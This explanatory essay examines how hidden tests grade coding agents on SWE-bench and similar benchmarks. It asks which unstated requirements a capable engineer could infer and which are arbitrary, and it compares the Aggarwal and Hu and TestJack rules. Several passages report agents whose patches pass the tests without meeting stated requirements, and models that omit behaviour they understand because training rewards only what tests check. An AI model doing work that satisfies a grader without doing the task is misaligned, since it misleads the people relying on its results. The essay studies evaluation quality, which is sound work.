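# Inferable conventions and arbitrary grader requirements in coding tasks

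## How can a coding task be graded on something its prompt never says?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits the files in a software project, runs commands and submits a set of changes, called a patch. Researchers evaluate these agents on tasks from real projects, and AI developers train models on similar tasks. In both cases, a program usually grades the patch by running tests that the agent never sees.

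Tests often check for more than the task description states. A capable engineer could infer some of these extra requirements from the surrounding code, its existing tests or the project's conventions. The others are choices that only whoever wrote the tests knew, and a correct solution can fail on them. Anyone who reads a benchmark score needs to know which kind of requirement caused a failure. The difference matters more in training, which reinforces whatever behaviour the tests accept.

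### The parts of a task

The usual method for building such tasks comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They drew on the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. From about 90,000 pull requests, Jimenez and colleagues kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. After trial runs, 2,294 remained.

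Each of these yields a task with four parts. The prompt is everything the agent is told in words, which here means the issue's title and description, plus any comments written before the pull request's first commit, since later ones might give the solution away. The issue text averages 195 words. The repository snapshot is the project's code just before the change, averaging about 438,000 lines outside the tests. The reference patch is the change that the maintainers merged, minus its tests. The hidden tests come from the same pull request. A script classifies changed files as tests if their paths contain a word like "test", and the rest make up the reference patch. The hidden tests and any accompanying scripts form the grader. Some later benchmarks include more in the prompt. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent also receives a list of requirements and notes on interfaces, as *Spec-Test Coverage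 Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains.

The hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original snapshot and must pass after the agent's change, so they check that the requested change works. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the snapshot and must still pass afterwards, so they check that the agent hasn't broken existing behaviour. About three in five SWE-bench tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

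Before admitting a task, Jimenez and colleagues ran its tests once without the reference patch and once with it. These runs show that the reference patch passes, but not that a different correct patch would. A task can therefore be admitted with an unstated requirement, which is anything the hidden tests demand that the prompt does not say.

### Why the tests carry details of one change

Developers who add tests to a pull request already know what it contains. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, attributes overly strict tests to developers writing them to validate one specific change, rather than to set a standard that any implementation could meet. This does no harm within the project, where the tests only need to accept the merged code, but it becomes a problem when someone reuses them to grade other people's solutions. The issue and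 the pull request also belong to a longer conversation between maintainers and contributors, and the prompt includes only the start of it.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They reasoned that programmers choose names for new functions more or less arbitrarily, so a test that calls a function by its name in the reference patch may be impossible to pass, even for a human developer. They therefore ran each task's tests without the reference patch, searched the logs for the two errors that Python raises when a name is missing, and dropped the tasks where they found either one.

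In pylint-4551, a SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many valid solutions fail on that import, before any of the file's tests can run. The same audit describes sympy-18199, where the original pull request fixed three issues in one mathematical function but the prompt describes only one of them. Agents often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

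A missing name is recognisable in a log, but when the tests require particular wording, the resulting failure looks the same there as one caused by an unfixed bug.

### A deprecation message settled out of sight

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that professional developers had screened for such faults. The task, scikit-learn-14520, concerns a widely used machine-learning library. The library has a tool that converts documents into numerical word weights, and one of the tool's methods accepts an argument named `copy`. A user noticed that the method ignores this argument and always behaves as if it were false. The user's issue report links to two lines of code and ends with the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

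The user doesn't propose a fix, and several would be reasonable. An engineer could make the argument work, remove it, or deprecate it, which means keeping it for now while warning users that it will be removed.

The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the code raises a `DeprecationWarning` with specific text. The text begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a second sentence about backward compatibility ending in version 0.24. The contributors chose this wording in their pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve.

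The test checks several things, and some are easier to infer than others. An engineer who had settled on deprecation could have worked out the removal date. Nothman (2017), in *Preparing a scikit-learn 0.18.2 bugfix release*, a message to the project's mailing list, refers to a "two versions deprecation policy", and two versions on from 0.22 is 0.24. The source code shows the habit as well. When a colleague asked how many deprecations the next release would bring, Nothman searched the code for that release's number. It is less clear whether an engineer could have inferred the choice to deprecate at all, since it was one of several sensible responses. No policy determines the wording of the sentence itself, such as "param" over "parameter" or "unused" over "ignored".

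A later release of scikit-learn kept the warning's exact wording but changed its type to `FutureWarning`. Python treats the old and new types as separate categories, so the project's own later code would fail the hidden test.

### From a failed test to a training signal

On a benchmark, a test like this costs the agent one mark. In reinforcement learning it does something further. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call it a standard recipe for software agents to pay out only when every hidden test passes. If a task has *m* tests, and *o*ₜ is 1 when test *t* passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is the product

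R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

and a single zero wipes out the rest. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same rule: 1 if the patch passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, otherwise 0.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the scikit-learn task, and all eight deprecate the argument competently but word the warning differently from the required sentence, so every reward is 0. Training compares the attempts, so the model learns nothing from the task when they all score the same. Now suppose one attempt includes the exact sentence, perhaps because the model was trained earlier on the scikit-learn source. In Xu and colleagues' default scheme, the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the others. The matching attempt gets 1, and each of the other seven gets minus one seventh. The update then makes the model less likely to produce the seven sound solutions and more likely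 to reproduce the memorized sentence.

When Xu and colleagues gave the model partial credit, rewarding it for the unweighted fraction of tests it passed, its performance collapsed early in training.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

There is still good reason to hide the tests from the agent, which could otherwise write code that satisfies those few cases and does nothing else. For an experiment in *RELIC*, a paper about teams of coding agents, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to audit CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents build features that interact. They argue that a benchmark may hide test code, inputs, edge cases and reference solutions, but not the standard for acceptable behaviour, which must have support in the task as the agent received it.

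Their example is a specification that calls for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common data format. A JSON file the agent has never seen is then a fair hidden test, because the agent knew that any valid file might appear. If the specification calls for JSON and CSV but the tests also require YAML, a third format, the evaluator has added a secret requirement. Likewise, a request for an error log does not justify a test that accepts only one undisclosed string.

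Du and colleagues found the YAML case in a CooperBench task built on the outlines library. In a task on the tiktoken library, the specification names a parameter `compress`, but the tests use `compression`. In a task on the click library, the specification requires error handling, but the tests check for the exact words "Editing failed".

The principle settles cases like these easily, but it helps less when the specification omits a requirement that the repository supplies. Suppose every other export function in a project offered JSON, CSV and YAML, and an issue asked for a new one "like the others" but included only JSON and CSV in its example. An engineer who followed the example and left out YAML would not have done what the issue asked. Whether a YAML test checks a hidden requirement depends on whether the repository counts as part of what the agent was given.

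### Stated, inferable and arbitrary

Most people who have had to sort such cases take the repository into account when deciding what a task requires. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks, defines a task's requirements as those the prompt states and those that follow from the prompt and the repository's documented behaviour. Aggarwal and Hu have language models list everything the fail-to-pass tests require and mark each item as specified, established by convention or existing code, or left open. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repository so that they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code resolves from real gaps in the prompt.

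A stated requirement is the simplest case. In a sympy task from the 2024 announcement, the issue shows that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that the same input now gives the right result.

An inferable convention is an unstated requirement that a capable engineer could work out from the prompt, the repository and common practice. The removal date in the scikit-learn warning is one: given the decision to deprecate in 0.22, the project's habit yields 0.24. (What exactly makes a requirement inferable takes more care to define.)

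A requirement is arbitrary if it fixes one of several reasonable choices and nothing available to the agent indicates which one. Aggarwal and Hu give the example of django-16667, from the web framework Django, where a date field in a form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but the hidden test passes only if the field returns the string "0-0-0". The field already returns other invalid dates as the user submitted them, so an engineer who followed that precedent would stop the crash but fail the test.

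A test that rejects a reasonable, correct solution in this way is overspecified, and a prompt that omits a requirement its reader cannot infer is underspecified. Both labels often describe the same mismatch, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether to fix the test or the prompt. The natural fix for `get_annotation` is to loosen the test, while the natural fix for the sympy task is to add the two missing issues to the prompt.

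Stated requirements cause little argument, and few people would defend "0-0-0" after seeing the issue. People disagree about the conventions between these two extremes, because a grader can be too strict or too lenient about them.

A grader that ignores unstated requirements accepts careless work. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from Django, which lets a programmer declare a default sort order for a type of record. The issue in django-14122 asks that the fields in this default be kept out of the part of a database query that groups rows. A careful engineer would make that change without altering how Django handles a sort order written explicitly into the query. The fail-to-pass test covers only the default order, and the pass-to-pass tests don't detect a change to explicit ordering either, so a patch that breaks it gets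 full marks.

A grader that treats too much as convention penalizes correct work, and this mistake is easy to make in hindsight. The test that imports `get_annotation` also imports an existing helper called `get_visibility`. That naming pattern narrows the choice of name but doesn't settle it, because `get_type_hint` fits equally well, and a solution doesn't need a separate helper at all. Someone could still argue that the pattern gave the answer away, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might intuit the need for such a function.

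It is also easier to prove that a test is too weak than that it is overspecified. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, one wrong patch that passes exposes a weak test. A patch that fails proves nothing by itself, because it may be wrong or it may be correct and unfairly rejected. To tell which, someone has to read an informal prompt and decide what it reasonably implied. Such judgments are needed often. Aggarwal and Hu's two model judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as overspecified, even though human reviewers had already screened that set for the same fault.

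## What makes an unstated requirement inferable and not arbitrary?

Two papers from autumn 2026 propose rules for deciding whether an unstated requirement is inferable or arbitrary, and the rules sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. Aggarwal and Hu look for a reasonable solution that the test would reject. *TestJack* checks whether most models meet the unstated requirement.

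### One rejected solution is enough

Aggarwal and Hu ask two language models, acting as judges, to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the prompt, but haven't seen the hidden tests or the original fix. Each developer writes a correct fix. The tests are overspecified if the judge decides that even one of these fixes would fail the fail-to-pass tests.

Aggarwal and Hu apply "every" only to reasonable fixes, because for almost any test someone can invent a strange program that fixes the bug and still fails. A fix is reasonable if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the prompt, and if it follows the whole prompt and handles both the reported case and closely related inputs. A detail is settled if the prompt states it or leaves only one reasonable choice. Merely mentioning a function doesn't settle every value the function might return.

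The judge then gives the task a score from 1 to 4. Aggarwal and Hu explain the scale to the judges with these invented examples:

| Score | What the tests check | Example issue | Example test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The behaviour in the prompt, almost word for word | `q.clear()` leaves items behind in the queue | The queue's length is 0 after `q.clear()` |
| 2, reasonably specified | Also what a careful reader would infer | `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0 | `round_half(2.5)` returns 3.0 and `round_half(-2.5)` returns -3.0 |
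| 3, mildly overspecified | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | An unknown export format raises a bare `KeyError`, and the user wants a clearer error | The error message is exactly "Unsupported format: 'xls'" |
| 4, significantly overspecified | Internal details of one particular fix | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes | The private function `_normalize_name()` turns the emoji into "?" |

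The line between inferable and arbitrary falls between scores of 2 and 3. The judge asks whether the detail is the only reasonable choice or one of several, which the author happened to pick. The line between 3 and 4 separates tests of behaviour a user could observe from tests of the program's internals. A task takes the score of its worst assertion, so one arbitrary detail among twenty fair ones is enough for a 3.

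Aggarwal and Hu add a tie-break rule that makes the standard stricter. A judge who can describe a reasonable correct fix that fails the test must give a score of at least 3, even if most developers would write what the test expects. Suppose the test expects "Unsupported format: 'xls'", which nine developers in ten would write, and the tenth would write "Cannot export to xls". The tenth developer's message is just as clear, so the requirement must score at least 3. A requirement is fair only if every reasonable correct fix satisfies it, however many developers would write that fix.

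### Letting the models act as readers

*TestJack* addresses the opposite concern, that agents pass a benchmark's tests without doing everything the task asks. It audits patches that have already passed. One AI agent splits the prompt into requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate and writes new tests for them. A new test counts against the patch only if the reference patch passes it and the audited patch fails. A second agent then discards the test if it demands something the prompt doesn't ask for. A patch that fails any of the remaining tests loses its pass.

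The audit covered five benchmarks and 8,862 attempts by recent models, of which 4,487 had passed. *TestJack* overturned 1,545 of those passes, or 34.4%, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of passes overturned ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 patches had passed. In one overturned case, the prompt for the music server Navidrome required a new database column to hold the paths of album images. The patch added a matching field to the program but never created the column. It passed because the only graded test checked whether a folder scan picked up an image's filename.

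That prompt stated the requirement outright, so the agent had no excuse for missing it. When a prompt only implies a behaviour, an agent that omits it may have been careless or may have had no way of knowing it was required. *TestJack* uses two older ideas to explain why authors leave such behaviours unstated.

The first comes from the philosopher of language H. P. Grice, who described the unspoken rules that make conversation work. *Maxim of Quantity*, from *An Animated and Narrated Glossary of Terms used in Linguistics*, sets out his rule that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. An author who follows this maxim omits whatever any reader would already know. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* explains that listeners can fill in the gaps because they expect speakers to behave this way. In a coding task, though, the author may have left a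 point out either because it seemed too obvious to mention or because they didn't care which way the engineer settled it.

The second idea is Noriaki Kano's "must-be" requirement, from research on product quality. Berger, Blauth, Boger and colleagues (1993), in *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality*, illustrate it with car brakes. Poor brakes make a driver unhappy, but good brakes only leave the driver neutral, because everyone expects them. *TestJack* concludes from this that customers don't bother to ask for such features. Software has many of them. For example, people who request an export button don't add that it should leave the original file intact.

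Omissions of this kind are harmless as long as author and reader take the same things for granted. For a prompt P, let A(P) be the implicit behaviour that its author intends and R(P) the part of it that a reader can infer. The trouble lies in the difference, which *TestJack* calls Δ(P):

Δ(P) = A(P) \ R(P)

The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". If Δ(P) is empty, the reader can recover everything the author left out. Otherwise the prompt is underspecified. The reference patch implements the behaviour in Δ(P) because the author knew about it, but the reader can't distinguish that behaviour from the incidental choices any program contains.

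Nobody can observe R(P) directly, so *TestJack* uses the models under evaluation as its sample of readers. Take a requirement q and a test for it. If the audit agent can quote a clause of the prompt that states q, then q is binding however many models ignore it. Otherwise *TestJack* counts the models that skip q, where a model skips q if most of its passing patches fail the test:

ρ(q) = (models that skip q) / (models with at least one passing patch)

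The rule classifies q as inferable if ρ(q) is at most one half, and patches that fail the test no longer count as passing. Otherwise, it classifies q as ambiguous and the prompt as at fault.

Suppose six models have passing patches on a task. If two of them skip q, ρ(q) is 2/6 (about 0.33). Most models inferred the requirement, so patches that lack it lose their pass. If four skip it, ρ(q) is 4/6 (about 0.67), and patches that lack it still pass. If three skip it, ρ(q) is exactly 0.5, which still counts as inferable, so with six models a single model can change the verdict. *TestJack* counts models instead of patches so that a model with many repeated runs doesn't dominate the result.

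*TestJack* applied this rule in a lighter version of the audit, which examines a few patches per task in depth and reruns the resulting tests on all the others. It classed a task as having an underspecified prompt if even one requirement was ambiguous. This covered 29 of 113 tasks in DeepSWE, 3 of 13 in SkillsBench and both of the tasks it audited in SWE-Marathon. The DeepSWE figure is the most informative, because engineers wrote those tasks from scratch and meant the tests to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. However, the lighter audit overturned 1,863 passes on the three benchmarks, and the full audit agreed with only 49% of those decisions. *TestJack* attributes most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts.

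One of the 29 tasks concerns Updo, a tool that monitors websites and sends an alert when one goes down. Under the prompt, a site counts as recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. With that number set to two, all seven audited patches reported the recovery with a streak of 2. The reference patch resets the counter to zero before reporting, so it gives a streak of 0. The prompt specifies when a different counter, for slow responses, resets to zero. Because it gives no such instruction for the recovery counter, a reader who follows Grice would probably infer that no such reset is necessary.

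In another task, all 30 audited patches departed from the reference. The prompt introduces a flag that records whether a scrolling log is "following" its newest entries, but doesn't define the flag for when automatic scrolling is off. The agents made it true whenever the view was at the bottom, while the reference makes it true only if automatic scrolling is also on. Applying Aggarwal and Hu's rule to both tasks would lead to the same verdict as *TestJack*'s, since the agents' choices were reasonable but would fail a test of the reference's choice.

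### The order of a list without duplicates

The rules disagree when several choices are reasonable but nearly everyone makes the same one. To measure false alarms, Aggarwal and Hu assembled tasks whose tests should be fair. Three human annotators had found no fault with the tests, and at least 90% of the 30 leading submissions had solved each task, using noticeably different code. The judges still flagged four of the 94 tasks held back for the final check. One fault they named was a test that requires a list to be in a particular order after the program removes its duplicates.

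A change to Sphinx, a tool for building documentation, involves the same kind of choice. Sphinx lists the places where each translatable phrase occurs, and it sometimes listed the same place twice. The fix puts the places in a set, which holds each item only once, and then sorts them. The accompanying test checks for three places in sorted order. The test also happens to add them in that order, so a fix that keeps the first occurrence of each place would pass without sorting. A fix that converts the list to a set and back also removes the duplicates, but it could fail the test because Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set.

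A real developer chose that last option in *Addressing problems raised in sphinx_issues #10104*, a proposed change on GitHub to the translation library Babel, using `list(set(locations))` to address the same complaint. A reviewer objected that this loses the original order. The developer replied that using a set didn't affect correctness and that users would want the list in alphabetical order anyway.

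Under Aggarwal and Hu's rule, a test that requires one order deserves a 3, because a fix that removes the duplicates resolves the issue. Under *TestJack*'s rule, the order would count as inferable, because nearly every agent produces it without being told to.

*TestJack* studies requirements that the official tests leave unchecked, and it sets aside official tests that demand more than the prompt does. Its formula wouldn't work unchanged on those tests, because ρ(q) includes only passing patches. Every passing patch satisfies whatever the official tests check, so ρ(q) would be zero for even the most arbitrary detail. To apply convergence to hidden tests, an auditor would have to include failed patches that solved the reported problem in some other way.

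With that adjustment, the two rules measure different things. Aggarwal and Hu's rule establishes whether a test could fail a sound solution, which depends only on the task. Convergence estimates how often that happens with current models. If nearly every agent returns the list in the expected order, the test hardly changes a leaderboard, but the occasional agent that chooses a different order still loses a full mark.

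Neither measurement alone can show whether a requirement is arbitrary. Aggarwal and Hu's rule addresses whether several choices are reasonable. Convergence is indirect evidence of whether anything available to the agent points to one of those choices, since readers who independently reach the same answer may have found something that led them there.

### Why models might agree

They may also have arrived there by habit. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had three models solve short programming exercises up to ten times each and grouped the resulting programs by how they behaved. One exercise, from the MBPP benchmark, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest integer. On at least 10% of the MBPP exercises, all ten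 of a model's programs behaved alike and were wrong. On versions of the exercises with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the share was between 23% and 55%.

Richter and Papadakis compared each model's programs only with one another, so their study doesn't show whether different models settle on the same wrong reading. It does support *TestJack*'s decision to count each model once, because ten programs from one model may all reflect a single reading. Agreement can also make a requirement look inferable when the description is unclear. If the list exercise's author had wanted the largest number of any kind, the same unanimous answer would have been correct, but the description would have been no clearer. Conversely, if most models misread a clear requirement that the prompt only implies, ρ(q) rises above one half and the error is wrongly attributed to the prompt.

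Six models are also a small sample. Richter and Papadakis use a formula for how much a run of identical answers can establish, and it applies to models as well if one treats them as independent readers. After k readers have all agreed, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of the next one disagreeing is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

That comes to 26% for ten readers and 39% for six. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because models that learned from much the same public code are less independent than the formula assumes. For SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, *TestJack* audited the patches of only one model, and with a single reader ρ(q) can only be 0 or 1.

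Agreement can also come from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the benchmark in training. A model that has memorized the merged change can reproduce its arbitrary details, and those details would then look inferable even though a new engineer on the project could never find them. This is less of a concern for the DeepSWE tasks because their reference patches don't come from a project's public history.

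A high ρ(q) can also mislead, because a model may understand a requirement and still leave it out. *TestJack* acknowledges this and gives two reasons why it happens. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't check, and the software that runs an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. The paper's list of ambiguous requirements may therefore include clear ones that most models leave out.

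A DeepSWE task on scc, a tool that counts lines of code, may be one of these. The prompt requires the program to honour file destinations and gives the example `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where a colon separates the output format from the path. Many patches mishandle paths that contain a colon, but the reference patch handles them correctly. *TestJack* regards the prompt as underspecified and proposes adding a sentence that tells the agent to split only at the first colon. One could equally argue that the prompt already covers the case, because Linux filenames may contain colons and the prompt doesn't exclude them. The number of patches that get this wrong can't show which view is right.

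Kano's method avoids this difficulty by asking customers. Berger and colleagues describe a questionnaire that asks about each feature twice, for example how the customer would feel if the brakes were good and how they would feel if the brakes were poor. If the customer is neutral about good brakes but dislikes poor ones, the method classes brakes as a must-be requirement, whether or not manufacturers remember to fit them. *TestJack* borrows the concept but looks at what agents build, so a feature that all users would take for granted can still count as ambiguous if most agents omit it.

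### Who decides what is reasonable?

Aggarwal and Hu's rule doesn't depend on what models do, but someone has to decide which fixes are reasonable. Their example of a fair inference shows how hard that can be. The issue reports that `round_half(2.5)` gives 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also checks that `round_half(-2.5)` gives -3.0. That follows if halves round away from zero. Under another common convention, halves round upward, so 2.5 becomes 3.0 and -2.5 becomes -2.0. `Math.round` works this way in Java and JavaScript. A developer used to those languages could write a fix that handles the reported case correctly and fails the test. The example arguably belongs at 3 under the tie-break rule, one step above where Aggarwal and Hu place it.

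Judges also disagree about real tasks, and one of the two models flagged about four times as many tasks known to be fine as the other did. Aggarwal and Hu therefore use the lower of the two scores, so a task counts as overspecified only when both judges flag it. This reduces false alarms, but "reasonable" then means whatever two particular models agree on. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro depends on the same word. OpenAI defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits requirements that the tests enforce and that are "not reasonably inferable", and leaves reviewers to decide which requirements are reasonably inferable.

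Names can be handled without a judge. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study of the hints that some benchmarks add to their prompts, proposes a mechanical rule. The rule collects the names that first appear in the reference patch or its tests, and keeps those defined in one and used in the other. It lists a function that the patch creates and a test calls, but not a helper that only the patch uses. According to the study, a name is an "unforced design choice" by the reference author, so a test that depends on it can fail a good solution.

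This simplifies Aggarwal and Hu's rule by leaving out the hard part, judging whether another name would have been reasonable, and assuming that one always would have been. The assumption usually holds, as it did for `get_annotation`. It is weaker in a project that already has a `CsvExporter` and a `JsonExporter`, where a request for YAML export leaves little doubt about what to call the new class. The simplified rule would list `YamlExporter` as a free choice because it compares only what the patch and the tests add. It also doesn't cover error messages, return values or the order of a list.

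Aggarwal and Hu's judges have a similar limitation. The imagined developers work in the repository, but the judges are given only the prompt and the changes to the test files. They can mark a requirement as settled by existing code only if that code appears in the few unchanged lines around a test. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that this can cause errors in both directions. A judge may flag a detail that the project's conventions settle, or accept one that the existing code makes impossible to satisfy.

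The dispute over Babel depended on this kind of evidence. The line the developer replaced had used a helper called `distinct`, which removes duplicates and preserves the order of the list. When the developer used a set in a second file, the reviewer suggested `distinct` there too. The complaint about duplicates gave no reason to prefer one order over another, but the existing line showed that Babel kept the original order.

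## What can a repository tell an engineer who was not told?

An engineer usually has more to go on than the single line of code in the Babel dispute: contribution guides, tool settings, tests, similar functions, habits that recur across the code, and the customs of the language. A written rule is stronger evidence than a habit because it states an obligation. A habit shows only what earlier developers did, so the engineer has to work out whether they did it on purpose and where else it applies.

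### Rules that a project states or enforces

The strongest evidence is a written rule, which many projects keep in a file called CONTRIBUTING. For example, the guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text, requires every code change to come with tests, updated documentation and a changelog entry (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*). A rule like this can state a requirement that nobody would guess from the code, along with its exceptions.

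A repository's written rules mostly cover how to present a change. Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, read the guidelines of 72 active GitHub projects. Of these, 72% covered style, 53% tests and 47% documentation, and the guidelines concentrated on details a tool could check. Such rules don't determine what a new function should return for an empty list.

Written rules can also be out of date, or developers may ignore them. When Elazhary and colleagues compared the guidelines with four weeks of activity in 53 of the projects, about 68% diverged significantly from their written process. Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026) got a more reassuring result in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, where they checked 1,537 passages from the guides and other files of 94 repositories against the current state of each project. Of these, 1,239 agreed with it, only 37 conflicted,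 and 261 could not be decided automatically. But these checks covered facts such as file paths, script names and software versions, and a guide can get all of those right while describing a review process that nobody follows.

Some projects also keep instruction files for coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found such files in effect in 53.5% of the repositories it studied. In the rest, an agent had to rely on documents written for people or on the code.

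Enforced configuration comes next. This means the settings for formatters, type checkers and the automated checks that run on each proposed change. An engineer can settle questions of form exactly by running the tool and seeing whether it accepts the code. Configuration is also more likely to be current than a guide, so if the guide gives a maximum line length of 80 characters and the formatter allows 100, the formatter is the better evidence. Configuration ranks lower only because it covers less. A formatter sets where a line breaks, but not which of two error types a function should raise. A setting may also apply to just one part of a project, and He and colleagues caution that a command in a single automated workflow doesn't establish an obligation for the whole repository.

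### What the existing code shows

Existing tests are the best evidence of behaviour because they record exact inputs and results. A change that breaks one is probably wrong unless the prompt calls for the break. For a new function, an engineer can only reason by analogy from tests of similar code. Tests also cover errors sparsely, though many of the disputed details lie there, and often none shows how a project words its errors. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, monitored the test suites of real Python systems as they ran and found that only 21.4% of the executed methods ever raised an exception. Among those methods, the median raised one in a tenth of its calls.

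After the tests, an engineer can look at sibling functions, which do a similar job to the new one. These can settle behaviour as well as style. Jinja's `groupby` filter, which sorts items into groups, became case-insensitive by default, "matching other comparison filters", according to the changelog. An engineer asked to add a case-sensitivity option could have worked out that default from the siblings. But `groupby` itself had been case-sensitive until then, and an engineer worried about breaking existing templates might have kept it that way. Siblings can't settle which precedent counts when two conflict, though Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precedent or Intent?* that coding agents tend to follow the code closest to the task.

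A pattern repeated across a project is weaker evidence, because frequency alone doesn't distinguish a rule from a habit. *A statistical approach for finding property-access errors* (2023) describes an older distinction between "must beliefs" and "may beliefs". If code follows a pointer to a location in memory, the programmer must have believed the pointer was valid. When two functions usually run in a certain order, the programmer may have believed the order mattered, but it may also be a coincidence.

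Researchers have been trying to learn conventions from code for more than a decade, and *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes several early tools. One of them, NATURALIZE, suggests names and formatting based on a project's own code. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014). Their experience with JUnit, a testing framework for Java, shows how a pattern can mislead. NATURALIZE suggested renaming a variable from `e` to `t`, but JUnit's developers refused because their rule was to use `e` consistently. When Allamanis and colleagues showed them the code that had prompted the suggestion, the developers treated the names there as mistakes and changed them.

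The general custom in a language is the weakest evidence, useful mainly when the project offers nothing better. Python's official style guide, PEP 8, recommends lowercase function names with underscores between words. According to the text reproduced in *pep 8 recommendations*, it allows `mixedCase` only where that style already prevails, so local custom takes precedence over general custom. Custom doesn't help when programmers' habits differ, as they do over how to round negative halves such as -2.5.

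### Form and content

Most of this evidence is about form: casing, prefixes, layout, and which files a change should touch. Convention less often determines content, such as which word to use for a new idea.

The following example is constructed. A library has 24 functions that turn text into values. All 24 names are in lowercase with underscores; 22 of them begin with `parse_` and two with `read_`. An issue requests a function that accepts text such as "1h30m" and returns a length of time. Twenty engineers each write a correct version and choose these names:

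| Name (constructed example) | Engineers |
|---|---|
| `parse_duration` | 8 |
| `parse_timedelta` | 5 |
| `parse_interval` | 3 |
| `parse_timespan` | 2 |
| `read_duration` | 1 |
| `read_interval` | 1 |

All 20 engineers follow the casing, and 18 use the usual prefix. The chance that two independent choices share a prefix is (18² + 2²)/20², or 82%. The chance that they share the whole name is (8² + 5² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1²)/20², or 26%. A hidden test that imports `parse_duration` would reject 12 of the 20 correct solutions, although nearly everyone followed the project's naming pattern.

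Real programmers agree even less. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues gave programming scenarios to 234 students and professional developers and estimated agreement with the same formula. Across 47 naming questions, the median chance that two people would choose the same name was 6.9%. The researchers had already removed differences in casing and corrected small spelling errors, so the disagreement was almost entirely about words and their order. For a function that checks whether a disk has room to extend a file, 44 answers contained 35 different names. Two later experiments found medians of 6.0% (*Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, 2024) and 4.9% (*Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research*, 2021).

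The wording of a prompt can narrow the choice of name without giving the name. When Feitelson and colleagues asked for a function to display a tic-tac-toe "board", the chance of a match was 19.5%, compared with 8.6% when they called it a "grid".

These participants had no repository to consult, which limits what the experiments show about coding tasks. Surrounding code supplies vocabulary. *A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion* (2021) cites evidence that a high percentage of the words in method names also occur in the code around them. But that code includes the method's own body, which the engineer has yet to write. In *Learning to Recommend Method Names with Global Context* (2022), a model that used information from the whole project produced names in the project's style but missed the original ones. It sometimes chose a synonym, put the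 same words in a different order or failed to use the project's acronym.

NATURALIZE is a good test of whether a project reuses its names consistently, but not of whether anyone could predict a new one. It recovered the original name 94% of the time, not far below its 98% for formatting. But it could decline to answer in half of the possible places, and the specific names it proposed all came from code it had already seen.

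The rule about form and content holds best for new ideas. If the constructed library already had a function called `format_duration`, most engineers would probably name its counterpart `parse_duration`. Similarly, when `groupby` was at issue, Jinja already had a convention for how comparison filters should treat capital letters. Convention can determine content when the new code is another instance of something the project's developers have already decided. It is difficult to establish what they decided and which new cases the decision covers.

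### From examples to a rule

He and colleagues built a system called RepoNorm to do this automatically. Before an agent receives any task, RepoNorm searches the repository for norms and records each one as a tuple of four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the rule, s is the scope (the files it governs), c is the condition that makes it apply, and e is any exception. In "For new tests, use pytest", the rule is to use pytest, a Python testing tool. The condition is that someone is adding a test, and there is no exception. If the project keeps its tests in a folder called `tests`, that folder is the scope.

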